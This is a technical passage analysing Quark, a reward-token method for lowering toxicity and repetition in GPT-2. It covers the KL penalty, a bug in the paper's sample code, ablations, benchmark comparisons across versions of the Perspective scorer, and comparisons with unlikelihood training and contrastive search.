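PPO's penalty, as Lu and colleagues describe it, runs the other way and relies on samples. It reduces the reward of each sampled text $y$:

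$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

The text comes from the trained model, so over many samples the logarithm averages to the divergence from the trained model to the original. A single sample can be far from that average, which makes the training signal noisy. In the example with "idiot", 999 draws out of 1,000 give a logarithm of about 0.10, and the one where the model writes "idiot" gives −4.6. PPO would give that insult a bonus, before taking its bad score into account.

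Quark calculates the divergence at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary and differentiates it directly, so there is no noise from sampling the next token. Lu and colleagues say this may make training easier. But the calculation is exact only for one position at a time. The preceding words come from the pool, which holds texts from many versions of the model, so adding up the positions does not give the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts.

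They also compared three versions of the penalty on the validation set:

| Penalty | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 3.1% | 13.29 |
| Approximate, from the sampled token | 0.194 | 3.8% | 13.86 |
| Exact, over the whole vocabulary | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.72 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the exact penalty trades a little reward for better language, while the approximate one makes both worse, perhaps because of noise. There is a simpler possible explanation. They give the approximate penalty as $\log(p_0/p_\theta)$. If the training program added it to the loss at the sampled token $y_t$, the objective at that position would be

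$$\log p_\theta(y_t)-\beta\big(\log p_0(y_t)-\log p_\theta(y_t)\big)=(1+\beta)\log p_\theta(y_t)-\beta\log p_0(y_t)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the trained weights. The rest is the ordinary log-likelihood times 1.05, and Adam, the optimiser Lu and colleagues used, largely cancels a constant factor like this. The approximate penalty would then have no effect, and the first two rows would be two runs of the same method. Their perplexities differ by 0.57, which is also the exact penalty's improvement over no penalty. If so, the table can't show that the exact penalty helps. The better evidence is that perplexity fell as they raised $\beta$.

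### A trap in the sample code

In an appendix, Lu and colleagues give the loss as a few lines of code for the machine learning library PyTorch, but the code reverses the direction of the KL penalty in their formula. It passes the original model's log-probabilities to the KL function as the first argument and the trained model's as the second. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.nn.functional.kl_div* treats the second argument as the target, and *KLDivLoss* weights the sum by the target's probabilities, so the code computes the divergence from the trained model to the original. The formula is probably what they intended, because their poster on Quark uses the same direction.

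The penalty is also on the wrong scale. By default, the function averages over every vocabulary entry at every position, and PyTorch warns that this doesn't return the true KL divergence. The code averages the log-likelihood over positions only. Because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, the penalty is about 50,000 times too small relative to the log-likelihood, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 has the effect of one of about 0.000001.

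To match the formula, a developer should:

- put the trained model's log-probabilities first and the original's second
- arrange both as tables with one row per position in the continuation, and choose the "batchmean" setting, which sums everything and divides by the number of rows
- line up the positions, because the trained model's input is one token longer
- leave out the K reward tokens from the trained model's output, because the original model has no probabilities for them

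The sample lines are for a different type of model from GPT-2, and Lu and colleagues trained with a batched version. Readers who plan to reuse their value of $\beta$ may want to check the released training code to see which KL direction and which average it was used with.

### Why Quark needs no value network

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the gradient of each text's log-probability by its reward. If scores are between 0 and 1, this makes every sampled text more probable, even the bad ones, and the model improves only because the update favors good texts slightly more. With few samples, that difference is small compared with the random variation from sampling. PPO's value network reduces this problem by predicting a score to compare with each text's actual score.

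Quark also makes every text in a batch more probable, but only after that text's own reward token. Good and bad texts don't compete because they follow different tokens. Quark doesn't multiply the gradient by the reward, so a run of extreme scores can't cause an extreme update, and it doesn't need a value network.

Quark and PPO both keep the original model in memory for the penalty, but PPO also has to store and train a value network. Quark instead adds five embeddings, which for GPT-2 large have 1,280 numbers each, or 6,400 in total, compared with the model's 774 million weights. Quark still updates all of those weights, and Lu and colleagues list training fewer of them as future work.

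The prediction of PPO's value network depends on the prompt, so PPO can identify a continuation that is good for a difficult prompt. Quark has no value network and ranks all continuations together, whatever their prompts. If continuations of a hostile prompt usually score around 0.3, one that scores 0.6 is a clear improvement, but it still lands in one of the lowest groups when the pool is full of scores above 0.9. Almost any continuation of a harmless prompt may land in the best group. The best token will then appear mostly before easy prompts, where it makes little difference, and rarely before hard ones. Quark therefore relies on the model to apply what it learns about the token from one kind of prompt to the other. Sorting within each prompt might help, but it would require several continuations per prompt, and the ablations don't test it.

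### Settings for toxicity and repetition

Lu and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Toxicity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 base, after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles |
| Groups (K) | 5 | 8 |
| Penalty weight (β) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Updates | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Warm-up updates | 800 | 3,000 |
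| Frequency of exploration | 16 | 8 |
| Computing time | about 100 GPU hours | about 600 GPU hours |

They trained on four Quadro RTX 8000 graphics cards. The toxicity run took about a day and the repetition run about six. They chose the number of groups and the penalty weight by trying combinations of 2 to 10 groups and weights from 0 to 0.3. For toxicity, they also tried exploration frequencies from 1 to 16. They chose 16, the highest they tried, so an even higher frequency might have worked better.

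Lu and colleagues call sampling new text with the current model "exploration". In the ablation, the frequency is the number of explorations per 8,000 updates. The toxicity run has exactly 8,000 updates, so a frequency of 16 means one exploration every 500 updates. For the 60,000-update repetition run, a frequency of 8 could mean 8 explorations per 8,000 updates, which is one every 1,000 updates and 60 in all, or 8 over the whole run, which is one every 7,500. With the longer interval, the model trains on old text for far longer before sampling again. Anyone repeating that run can check the interval beforehand in the repetition code, which is in a separate branch of the repository that Lu and colleagues released.

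The toxicity run used 85,000 training prompts. Sampling one continuation per prompt 16 times produces 1.36 million texts, and Perspective has to score all of them. At a tenth of a second per request, scoring them one after another would take about 38 hours. The Perspective team raised the request quota for Lu and colleagues.

Training uses fewer texts than that, since 8,000 updates of 128 texts each draw 1.02 million examples. Training also draws earlier texts more often. A text from the original model is in the pool from the start, so it is drawn 2.5 times on average. A text from the last sampling before training ends has about a 5% chance of being drawn. Over the whole run, about a fifth of the examples come from the original model, although its texts make up only a sixteenth of the final pool. These figures assume that the program follows the pseudocode above. If it does, giving recent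 texts a greater chance of selection would be an obvious thing to try.

The released code runs the toxicity experiment with a single command, but it needs a key for Perspective, which scores toxicity, so users will have to connect another scorer once that service closes. Lu and colleagues have also released the models trained to reduce toxicity and repetition.

### Which parts of the loop matter

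Lu and colleagues changed parts of the loop one or two at a time and measured toxicity on the validation prompts.

| Source of new text | Training | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model with the best token | all groups, with tokens | 0.194 | 3.5% |
| Current model with a random token | all groups, with tokens | 0.286 | 10.9% |
| Original model | all groups, with tokens | 0.291 | 18.3% |
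| Current model without a token | best group only, no tokens | 0.263 | 14.6% |

The run that sampled only from the original model is the closest to plain labelling, because the model learns the reward tokens from a large sample of GPT-2's ordinary output. It scored 0.291, while unmodified GPT-2 large scored 0.527 on the test prompts. The two scores come from different sets of prompts, but if the sets are about equally difficult, labelling alone accounts for about 70% of Quark's reduction in toxicity and the loop accounts for the rest.

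That result is far better than the first trial of control tokens by Gehman and colleagues, which used coarse and probably unbalanced labels. Quark's five tokens are equally common, and each describes a single short continuation. The models and the amount of training also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but it supports the view that the early failure had more to do with the labels than with the idea of control tokens.

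Sampling with a random token barely lowered average maximum toxicity compared with sampling from the original model, although fewer prompts produced a toxic text (10.9% against 18.3%). Lu and colleagues explain that random tokens spread the sampling evenly over good and bad text, which lowers the chance of finding something better. The group sizes are consistent with this explanation. With random tokens, only a fifth of the new texts come from the best token, about enough to fill the best group. When all new texts come from the best token, the best group holds only the top fifth of them, and each round selects again from text that earlier rounds already improved.

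The variant in the last row omits the tokens. It generates text with the model, trains the model on the best fifth of the pool, and repeats. It scored 0.263, which was better than labelling without exploration but well short of the full method. Lu and colleagues take this result as evidence that the tokens are useful.

It's weaker evidence than it looks, because the run differs from the full method in two ways. It has no tokens, and it trains only on the best group. Another run also trained on the best group alone but kept the best token in front. It reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.115, though its text was much less fluent and diverse. Toxicity was more than twice as high without the token, even though a token that stands before every training text and every prompt carries no information about the text and should change very little. Either the runs differed in some other way that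 the description leaves out, or results vary a lot from one run to the next.

Lu and colleagues report no error bars because they lacked the resources for enough repeated runs. It still seems safe to conclude that the model should sample with its best token, since two separate ways of weakening exploration both produced a large gap, from 0.194 to roughly 0.29. This table gives weaker evidence that the tokens themselves beat repeated filtering.

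With the number of updates held fixed, exploring more often lowered toxicity and made the output more diverse. Fresh text makes the model less likely to memorise its training data. If the run had trained only on its first 85,000 texts, it would have used each of them about 12 times. As exploration became more frequent, output perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger pool reduces overfitting at first, and that later the push for lower toxicity starts to reduce language quality somewhat. Each additional exploration requires generating and scoring another 85,000 texts, so a developer who pays for each score may prefer far fewer than 16 explorations.

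## How far Quark reduces toxicity

### The test

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that Gehman and colleagues took from web text. They trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 of these prompts and tested it on 10,000 others that were not toxic themselves. They put the highest-reward token before each test prompt and drew 25 continuations using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. Perspective, which had supplied the reward during training, also scored these continuations.

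Average maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both depend only on the most toxic of a prompt's 25 continuations, and the cut-off for a toxic text is a score of 0.5. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.60, the prompt contributes 0.60 to the average maximum and counts towards the toxicity probability, although its mean score is only 0.07. If the highest score is 0.45, the prompt contributes 0.45 to the average maximum but doesn't count towards the toxicity probability.

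### The results

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on WritingPrompts, a dataset of prompts for short stories that they hadn't used in training.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity probability, RealToxicityPrompts | Average maximum toxicity, WritingPrompts | Toxicity probability, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large unchanged | 0.527 | 52.0% | 0.572 | 61.0% |
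| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 0.544 | 59.0% |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 0.442 | 36.3% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 0.261 | 5.0% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 0.343 | 15.6% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 0.234 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 0.193 | 1.8% |

DAPT continues GPT-2's training on non-toxic web text. DExperts adjusts GPT-2's next-token probabilities using two other language models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert", without changing GPT-2's weights. Lu and colleagues ran PPO themselves and took the other baseline figures from Liu and colleagues, who introduced DExperts in 2021. In those figures, PPLM barely reduces toxicity, although it ranked first in the 2020 comparison by Gehman and colleagues.

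On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 5,200 of the 10,000 prompts, and Quark did so for 350. If the risk were the same for every prompt, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from about one in 35 to one in 700.

PPO achieved most of the same reduction, at 4.4% (440 prompts) compared with Quark's 3.5%. Random variation in the prompts and continuations would typically move this difference by about 0.3 percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the training often enough to measure how much the results vary from run to run. Another PPO run, or one with better settings, might close a gap this small. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Quark's larger lead over DExperts.

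Quark did at least as well on the story prompts in WritingPrompts as on the kind of prompt it was trained on. Its toxicity probability was only 1.8%, even though unmodified GPT-2 was more toxic on the story prompts. The training evidently carried over to prompts other than web sentences. However, Perspective scored both tests, so any kind of toxicity it misses would have gone unnoticed in both.

### What human raters found

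Lu and colleagues also had people compare Quark's text with that of the six other models. They drew 100 prompts at random from each dataset and took two continuations per model. This gives 200 pairs for each other model on each dataset, or 100 if the 1,200 pairs they report cover both datasets. For each pair, three raters said which text was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

| Quark compared with | Quark less toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Other model less toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Quark less toxic, WritingPrompts | Other model less toxic, WritingPrompts |
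|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21% | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| PPLM | 20% | 8% | 25% | 8% |
| GeDi | 15% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| DAPT | 12% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 15% | 8% |

In Lu and colleagues' table, the raters scored Quark better than the baselines in 32 of 36 comparisons of toxicity, topicality and fluency, and the other four were ties. On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark tied with DAPT and PPO on toxicity and with DExperts on topicality. On WritingPrompts, it tied with GPT-2 on topicality. Lu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that the raters found Quark less toxic, more topical and more fluent than every baseline on both datasets.

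Some of those leads are small. If there were 200 pairs, the result against DExperts on RealToxicityPrompts was 28 to 20, which chance could easily produce. The result against GPT-2 was 42 to 14, which is unlikely to be chance.

Quark and DAPT tied in the human ratings, although Perspective found at least one toxic text among 25 continuations for 36% of DAPT's prompts and 3.5% of Quark's. The raters saw only single continuations, which were much less likely to be toxic. If every prompt carried equal risk, the 36% figure would mean that about 1.8% of DAPT's continuations were toxic, so 200 pairs would be expected to include three or four toxic texts from DAPT and probably none from Quark. Judgements about milder rudeness could easily obscure such a small difference. The ratings are therefore good evidence that Quark is less toxic than unmodified GPT-2, but the sample is too small to rank the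 best methods.

### Harder prompts and newer models

All 10,000 test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts were non-toxic, so the results don't show how Quark handles abusive prompts. GPT-2 is far more toxic after such prompts. The equal-risk estimate above implies that Quark divided the odds of a toxic continuation by about 21. If it did the same for a prompt that GPT-2 follows with a toxic continuation 30% of the time, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would still be about 40%. A developer whose users write hostile prompts should therefore expect a higher chance than 3.5%.

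A later experiment with another method suggests that results on GPT-2, which dates from 2019, don't carry over exactly to newer models. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (*TRACE Back from the Future*, 2025) ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 large and Gemma-2B, a newer model from Google. They trained both with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model.

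| Model | Average maximum toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Toxicity probability before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.385 | 0.180 | 25.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.359 | 0.222 | 23% | 6% |

GPT-2 and Gemma started out about equally toxic, but DPO lowered the toxicity probability by 90% on GPT-2 and by only 74% on Gemma. Weng and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts for Gemma and didn't test Quark on it. Quark's effect may or may not shrink similarly, so a developer would have to measure it on the model in question.

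### Scores from different years

In the table above, unmodified GPT-2 large has a toxicity probability of 25.4%, but Lu and colleagues report 52.0% for the same model. Both groups used the 10,000 test prompts chosen by Liu and colleagues and drew 25 continuations of each with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Jigsaw retrained Perspective between the two evaluations.

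In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a recent version of Perspective to rescore all the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, and the ranking changed. They conclude that studies that reuse old toxicity scores may have inaccurate findings.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) rescored the released Quark model with the version of Perspective available between September and November 2023. Average maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.148, compared with 0.196 in the Quark paper, and toxicity probability was 1.8%, compared with 3.5%.

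Weng and colleagues list Quark with its 2022 score in the same table as methods they scored themselves. An appendix gives the origin of most rows:

- They copied Quark and PPO from Lu and colleagues.
- They copied DExperts, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi from Liu and colleagues.
- They copied two other methods, MuCoLa and FUDGE, from a third study.
- They ran DPO and their own method, TRACE, themselves.

The appendix doesn't list unmodified GPT-2 among the copied rows, and the model's score matches neither earlier study, so the Quark paper presumably reports a new measurement. Mixing scores from different sources makes PPLM (0.520) and DAPT (0.428) appear more toxic than unmodified GPT-2 (0.385), although both scored below GPT-2 when all three scores came from the same study.

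TRACE itself applies the formula for conditioning on a good label while the model is generating. At each position, it multiplies the probability of a token by the estimated chance that the finished text will be clean:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{good})\;\propto\;p_{\text{LM}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\times p_{\text{HMM}}(\text{good}\mid x_{\le t})$$

Computing that chance exactly with GPT-2 would require summing over every possible continuation. Weng and colleagues therefore train a hidden Markov model (HMM) on 10 million text samples from GPT-2. An HMM moves among a fixed set of hidden states, here 4,096, and each state has its own probabilities for the next token. The classifier assigns one weight to each token in the vocabulary and multiplies the weights over the text, which makes the sum over continuations quick to compute.

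Quark learns the effect of the label by changing GPT-2's weights, whereas TRACE leaves them unchanged. Preparing TRACE's HMM took about 20 hours on one GPU. After that, a classifier for a new property takes about ten seconds to train, and generation with TRACE is about 10% slower. Quark's toxicity run took about 100 GPU hours, and a different scorer would require a new run.

Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* by estimating the HMM's current state from GPT-2's internal representation of the preceding text. They call the new version LTLA. Their table still lists Quark's 2022 score.

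For a fairer comparison, the table below measures the methods that come closest to Quark, each against a GPT-2 score from about the same time. The 2023 rescoring covered only Quark, so the table compares the rescored Quark model with the GPT-2 score from Weng and colleagues.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | GPT-2 scores used for comparison | Reduction in average maximum toxicity | Reduction in toxicity probability |
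|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2022 score | 0.218 | 4.4% | 0.527 and 52.0% | 59% | 92% |
| Quark, 2022 score | 0.196 | 3.5% | 0.527 and 52.0% | 63% | 93% |
| Quark, 2023 score | 0.148 | 1.8% | 0.385 and 25.4% | 62% | 93% |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 0.385 and 25.4% | 53% | 90% |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 0.385 and 25.4% | 51% | 90% |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 1.6% | 0.385 and 25.4% | 58% | 94% |
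| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% | 0.385 and 25.4% | 61% | 94% |

In the published tables, DPO, TRACE and LTLA all have lower average maximum toxicity than Quark, which scores 0.196. With its 2023 score, Quark has the lowest average maximum toxicity in this table, but its toxicity probability is slightly higher than that of LTLA and the stronger version of TRACE. The differences are small, and Perspective may have changed again between the 2023 rescoring and the later tests, so these numbers don't show that any of the other methods is clearly better or worse than Quark at reducing toxicity.

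Even the 2022 comparison with GPT-2 may mix versions of Perspective, because Lu and colleagues scored Quark in 2022 but took their GPT-2 score from the 2021 study. If Perspective had already become more lenient, part of the apparent reduction would be due to the scorer. Comparing Quark's old scores with GPT-2's newer, lower ones gives a pessimistic estimate. Average maximum toxicity then falls by 49%, from 0.385 to 0.196, and toxicity probability falls by 86%, so the reduction is still large.

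The rescoring also suggests that Quark's gains don't depend on quirks of the classifier version it trained on. Quark never trained against the 2023 version of Perspective, yet its relative reduction in toxicity under that version is almost the same as before. But this isn't an independent check on whether Quark merely exploited the classifier, because successive versions of Perspective probably share many of their mistakes.

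### Replacing the reward tokens

The 2023 rescoring was part of a test of ALT, a method that keeps Quark's loop but replaces its five new tokens with ordinary words, ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". At generation time, the prompt begins with "nontoxic". On RealToxicityPrompts, ALT reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.082 and a toxicity probability of 0.4%, compared with 0.148 and 1.8% for the rescored Quark model.

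Abadal Lloret and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change from tokens to words. That is plausible, since GPT-2 has already seen words like "toxic" in many contexts, while the embedding of a new token means nothing at first. But the two training runs differed in other ways:

- ALT's loss has an extra term that rewards varied next-token probabilities.
- ALT made 32,000 updates with batches of 32, and Quark made 8,000 with batches of 128. Both used the same number of examples and the same initial learning rate, but ALT had four times as many chances to change its weights.
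- ALT was tested at about the time it was trained, with Perspective as both reward and judge. Quark had trained against a version more than a year older.

The comparison on WritingPrompts is even less reliable. Abadal Lloret and colleagues give Quark an average maximum toxicity of 0.193, which matches the 2022 figure to three decimal places, so they seem not to have rescored Quark on that dataset. ALT's score of 0.113 therefore probably comes from a different version of Perspective than Quark's.

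The ALT paper also reports that ALT reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO, but this compares ALT's score of 0.082 with PPO's score from 2022. If rescoring had lowered PPO's score by the same proportion as Quark's, it would have been about 0.165, and ALT's reduction would have been about 50%.

Their experiment on summarising Reddit posts gives a cleaner comparison, because they trained Quark themselves with the same reward model and data. The starting model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

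| Method | Average reward | Share of comparisons won against PPO, with GPT-4 as judge | Average length of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 67.5 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49.4 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46.1 |

Feedback in words did better than reward tokens on both measures, although the difference in reward is small. Quark scored higher than PPO on the reward it had trained on, but GPT-4, which had no part in the training, rated PPO's summaries better in most cases. GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, and PPO's were the longest, but length can't be the whole explanation because ALT's summaries were shorter than Quark's and still did as well as PPO's. A similar gap between reward and quality could exist for toxicity, where the same reward has usually been used for both training and evaluation.

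Abadal Lloret and colleagues had to change how Quark sorts samples to make it work on summaries. They generated 96 summaries of each post and ranked them against each other instead of ranking the summaries of all posts together. This keeps easy prompts from filling the best group, and they call it crucial for training. The experiment doesn't show whether the change would also help Quark reduce toxicity.

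In another version, GPT-3.5 gave more detailed feedback by writing free-form comments on each summary instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. After six rounds, the model being trained was no better than at the start, possibly because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. Fixed labels from GPT-3.5 worked better in a dialogue task.

The label can also be a number. SteerLM (Dong and colleagues, 2023) conditions the model on numerical scores for several qualities. Abadal Lloret and colleagues built their own version for the dialogue task, with labels such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". This version became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer, whereas ALT increased the share of replies that were both harmless and very helpful. Because they tested their own adaptation, the result is weak evidence against the original SteerLM.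 Rewards-in-Context (Yang and colleagues, 2024) also conditions on rewards and is meant to balance several objectives. Lu and colleagues had suggested controlling several rewards at once as future work for Quark.

*Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) describes TOLE, a method that rewards individual tokens instead of giving the whole text a single score. It sorts the rewards into bands, much as Quark sorts its samples, then adds random noise to make it harder for the model to exploit the scorer. In a detoxification test, a variant with one score per sentence learned much more slowly than the token-level version. Quark also uses one score per text, so it might learn slowly for the same reason. But TOLE uses its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning rather than as labels in front of the text, so the result doesn't show how much a finer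 label would speed up Quark.

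## Reducing repetition

Quark's other main test was on repetition. Language models sometimes get stuck on a phrase and repeat it until they reach the length limit. In one sample, a model had to list the languages in a song's lyrics. It began with French, Spanish and Italian, then wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times.

### Why models loop

That sample comes from *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), which attributes the repetition to maximum likelihood training. The training loss depends on the probability of the correct token and gives little weight to which token ranks first, but greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token. The model is also trained only on human text, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. In tests on Wikipedia articles, 43% of the n-token sequences in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with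 0.5% in human text. The model predicted recent words too often even when the preceding text was human-written. Its top prediction was one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

That preference can turn into a loop because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a model can still leave a loop. As long as the loop lasts, the context is fixed, so the probability of one more copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a loop has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 95%. Sampling from the full distribution then has a 77% chance of producing another copy and an 8% chance of producing ten more. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 doesn't either, because a token with a probability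 of 95% exceeds the threshold by itself, so no other token can be sampled.

Real models reach such probabilities within a few repetitions. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the context of eleven open models. For between 71% and 100% of the passages, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 could not break out of the repetition during the last ten repetitions. Sampling from the full distribution could do so for every passage.

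### A score that a program can compute exactly

Unlike a toxicity classifier, a program that counts repetition makes no errors, and it can also identify the token that completes a repeated sequence. A training loss can therefore penalize that token directly, as in unlikelihood training.

Quark doesn't use this information. Its reward is the diversity score of the whole text, which multiplies the shares of distinct pairs, triples and groups of four. If "the cat sat" appears four times in a row and each word is one token, the text has 12 tokens and 11 pairs, but only three distinct pairs ("the cat", "cat sat" and "sat the"). It also has three distinct sequences among its 10 triples and three among its 9 groups of four:

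$$\frac{3}{11}\times\frac{3}{10}\times\frac{3}{9}\approx 0.03$$

Human text scores below 1 on this measure. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* by Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), human continuations of Wikipedia passages scored 0.95, with 3.9% of their token pairs repeated. The reward would therefore be higher for unnaturally varied text than for ordinary writing.

Scores from Su and colleagues show why Quark needs an equal mix of greedy and nucleus samples. After ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia, GPT-2 base scored 0.04 with greedy decoding and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. If the data pool started with only greedy samples, even its best group would be mostly loops. If it started with only nucleus samples, nearly every score would be close to 0.94, and the reward tokens would mark differences too small to matter. With both, the upper groups start as mostly nucleus samples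 and the lower groups as mostly loops, and greedy samples can then move up the ranking as they improve.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues add a second term to the usual loss at each position $t$:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;-\;\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of the correct token $x_t$. The second lowers the probability of every token in $C_t$, the set of tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct one. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. When $\alpha$ is 1, an unwanted token adds 0.11 to the loss if its probability is 10% and 2.30 if its probability is 90%, so the penalty is largest when the model is close to getting stuck repeating itself.

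When training lowers the probability of an unwanted token, some of that probability moves to other unsuitable tokens. With $\alpha = 1$ and a single unwanted token whose probability is above 50%, each update raises the raw scores of all the other tokens, however unsuitable. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the method for this and finds a sequence-level version more effective.

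In the sequence-level version, the model greedily continues a passage, and the loss then penalises each token that belongs to a repeated sequence. The model thus trains on the loops it actually produces, as Quark's model does. Welleck and colleagues compared the versions using a 16-layer Transformer and greedy decoding:

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
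| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates. On GPT-2, it cut repeated four-token sequences from 50.6% to 4.2%. Korbak and colleagues later tried unlikelihood training on toxic text during pretraining.

### The test on Wikipedia

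Lu and colleagues had their trained GPT-2 base model greedily continue test passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. They copied the automatic scores for the maximum likelihood, unlikelihood and SimCTG models from Su and colleagues, who introduced SimCTG.

GPT-2's internal vectors for tokens in the same sentence are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities above 0.95. Su and colleagues argue that this encourages repetition, so their method, SimCTG, uses a loss that pushes the vectors of different tokens apart.

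MAUVE, the fourth measure in the table, compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text. A higher score means the two are closer, and human text scores 1. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts real Wikipedia text, and lower is better. It differs from output perplexity, which another model computes from the generated text.

| Model, greedy decoding | Rep-2 | Rep-3 | Diversity score | MAUVE | Perplexity on real text |
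|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 69.21 | 65.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 24.23 |
| SimCTG | 67.36 | 63.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 23.82 |
| Quark | 39.89 | 30.62 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 26.22 |
| Unlikelihood training | 24.12 | 13.35 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 28.57 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 18.76 | 12.14 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 27.97 |
| Human text | 3.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

(Su and colleagues give the first perplexity as 24.32, so the 24.23 in the Quark paper is probably a misprint.)

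Quark alone removed a little over 40% of the repeated pairs, unlikelihood training removed about 65%, and the two combined removed 73%. The combination still left almost five times as many repeated pairs as in human text. Quark scores higher than unlikelihood training on MAUVE, although its text is more repetitive.

The samples suggest a reason. Given a passage about an air force officer called Headlam, the maximum likelihood model wrote that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. Quark's model did not keep repeating an identical sentence, but it still listed one promotion or appointment after another. The unlikelihood model's text soon broke down into angle brackets and stray symbols, as one might expect from a loss that can raise the probability of unsuitable tokens. The model trained with both methods wrote a readable biography, but it said that Headlam founded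 the Georgia Institute of Technology in 1951. The institute dates from the 19th century, and the reward does not penalize such errors.

All three models that repeat less predict real text worse than the maximum likelihood model. Perplexity is 8% higher for Quark, 18% higher for unlikelihood training and 15% higher for the two combined. But Quark's top guess is right slightly more often, at 41.6% of positions compared with 39.6% for the maximum likelihood model. Training on its own samples may have made Quark more confident, which raises perplexity only when the top guess is wrong.

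### Changing the decoding instead

Su and colleagues used the same fine-tuned GPT-2, with no training against repetition, and got a diversity score of 0.94 and a MAUVE score of 0.90 from nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. Both scores are better than any that Quark or unlikelihood training achieved with greedy decoding. Someone who only wants GPT-2 to stop repeating itself in open-ended text can switch to nucleus sampling and avoid the roughly 600 GPU hours that Quark's repetition run took.

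SimCTG also looks much weaker in the table than it is, because it is meant to be used with its own decoding method, contrastive search. This method takes the few most probable tokens at each step and lowers each one's score according to how closely its vector resembles that of any earlier token. With contrastive search, SimCTG's output had practically the same amount of repetition as human text, with a rep-2 of 3.93 and a diversity score of 0.95, and its MAUVE score was 0.94. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) reports that the method works about as well on an unmodified GPT-2 large, but that GPT-2 small needs SimCTG's training.

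Training is still useful because sampling can make a text drift away from its opening, and because people usually want the most probable output in tasks like translation. Welleck and colleagues asked people to compare texts from their best model, produced with beam search (which is like greedy decoding but keeps several candidate texts), with texts produced by nucleus sampling from the maximum likelihood model. Crowdworkers preferred the texts from Welleck's model in 59% of comparisons, which could be due to chance, but language researchers preferred them in 83%, which is unlikely to be.

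### Why the combination works best

Lu and colleagues aren't surprised that unlikelihood training beats Quark used alone, because its loss measures repetition directly and has a gradient. Quark gives a whole text a single label, so the model has to learn from many examples which part caused the bad score.

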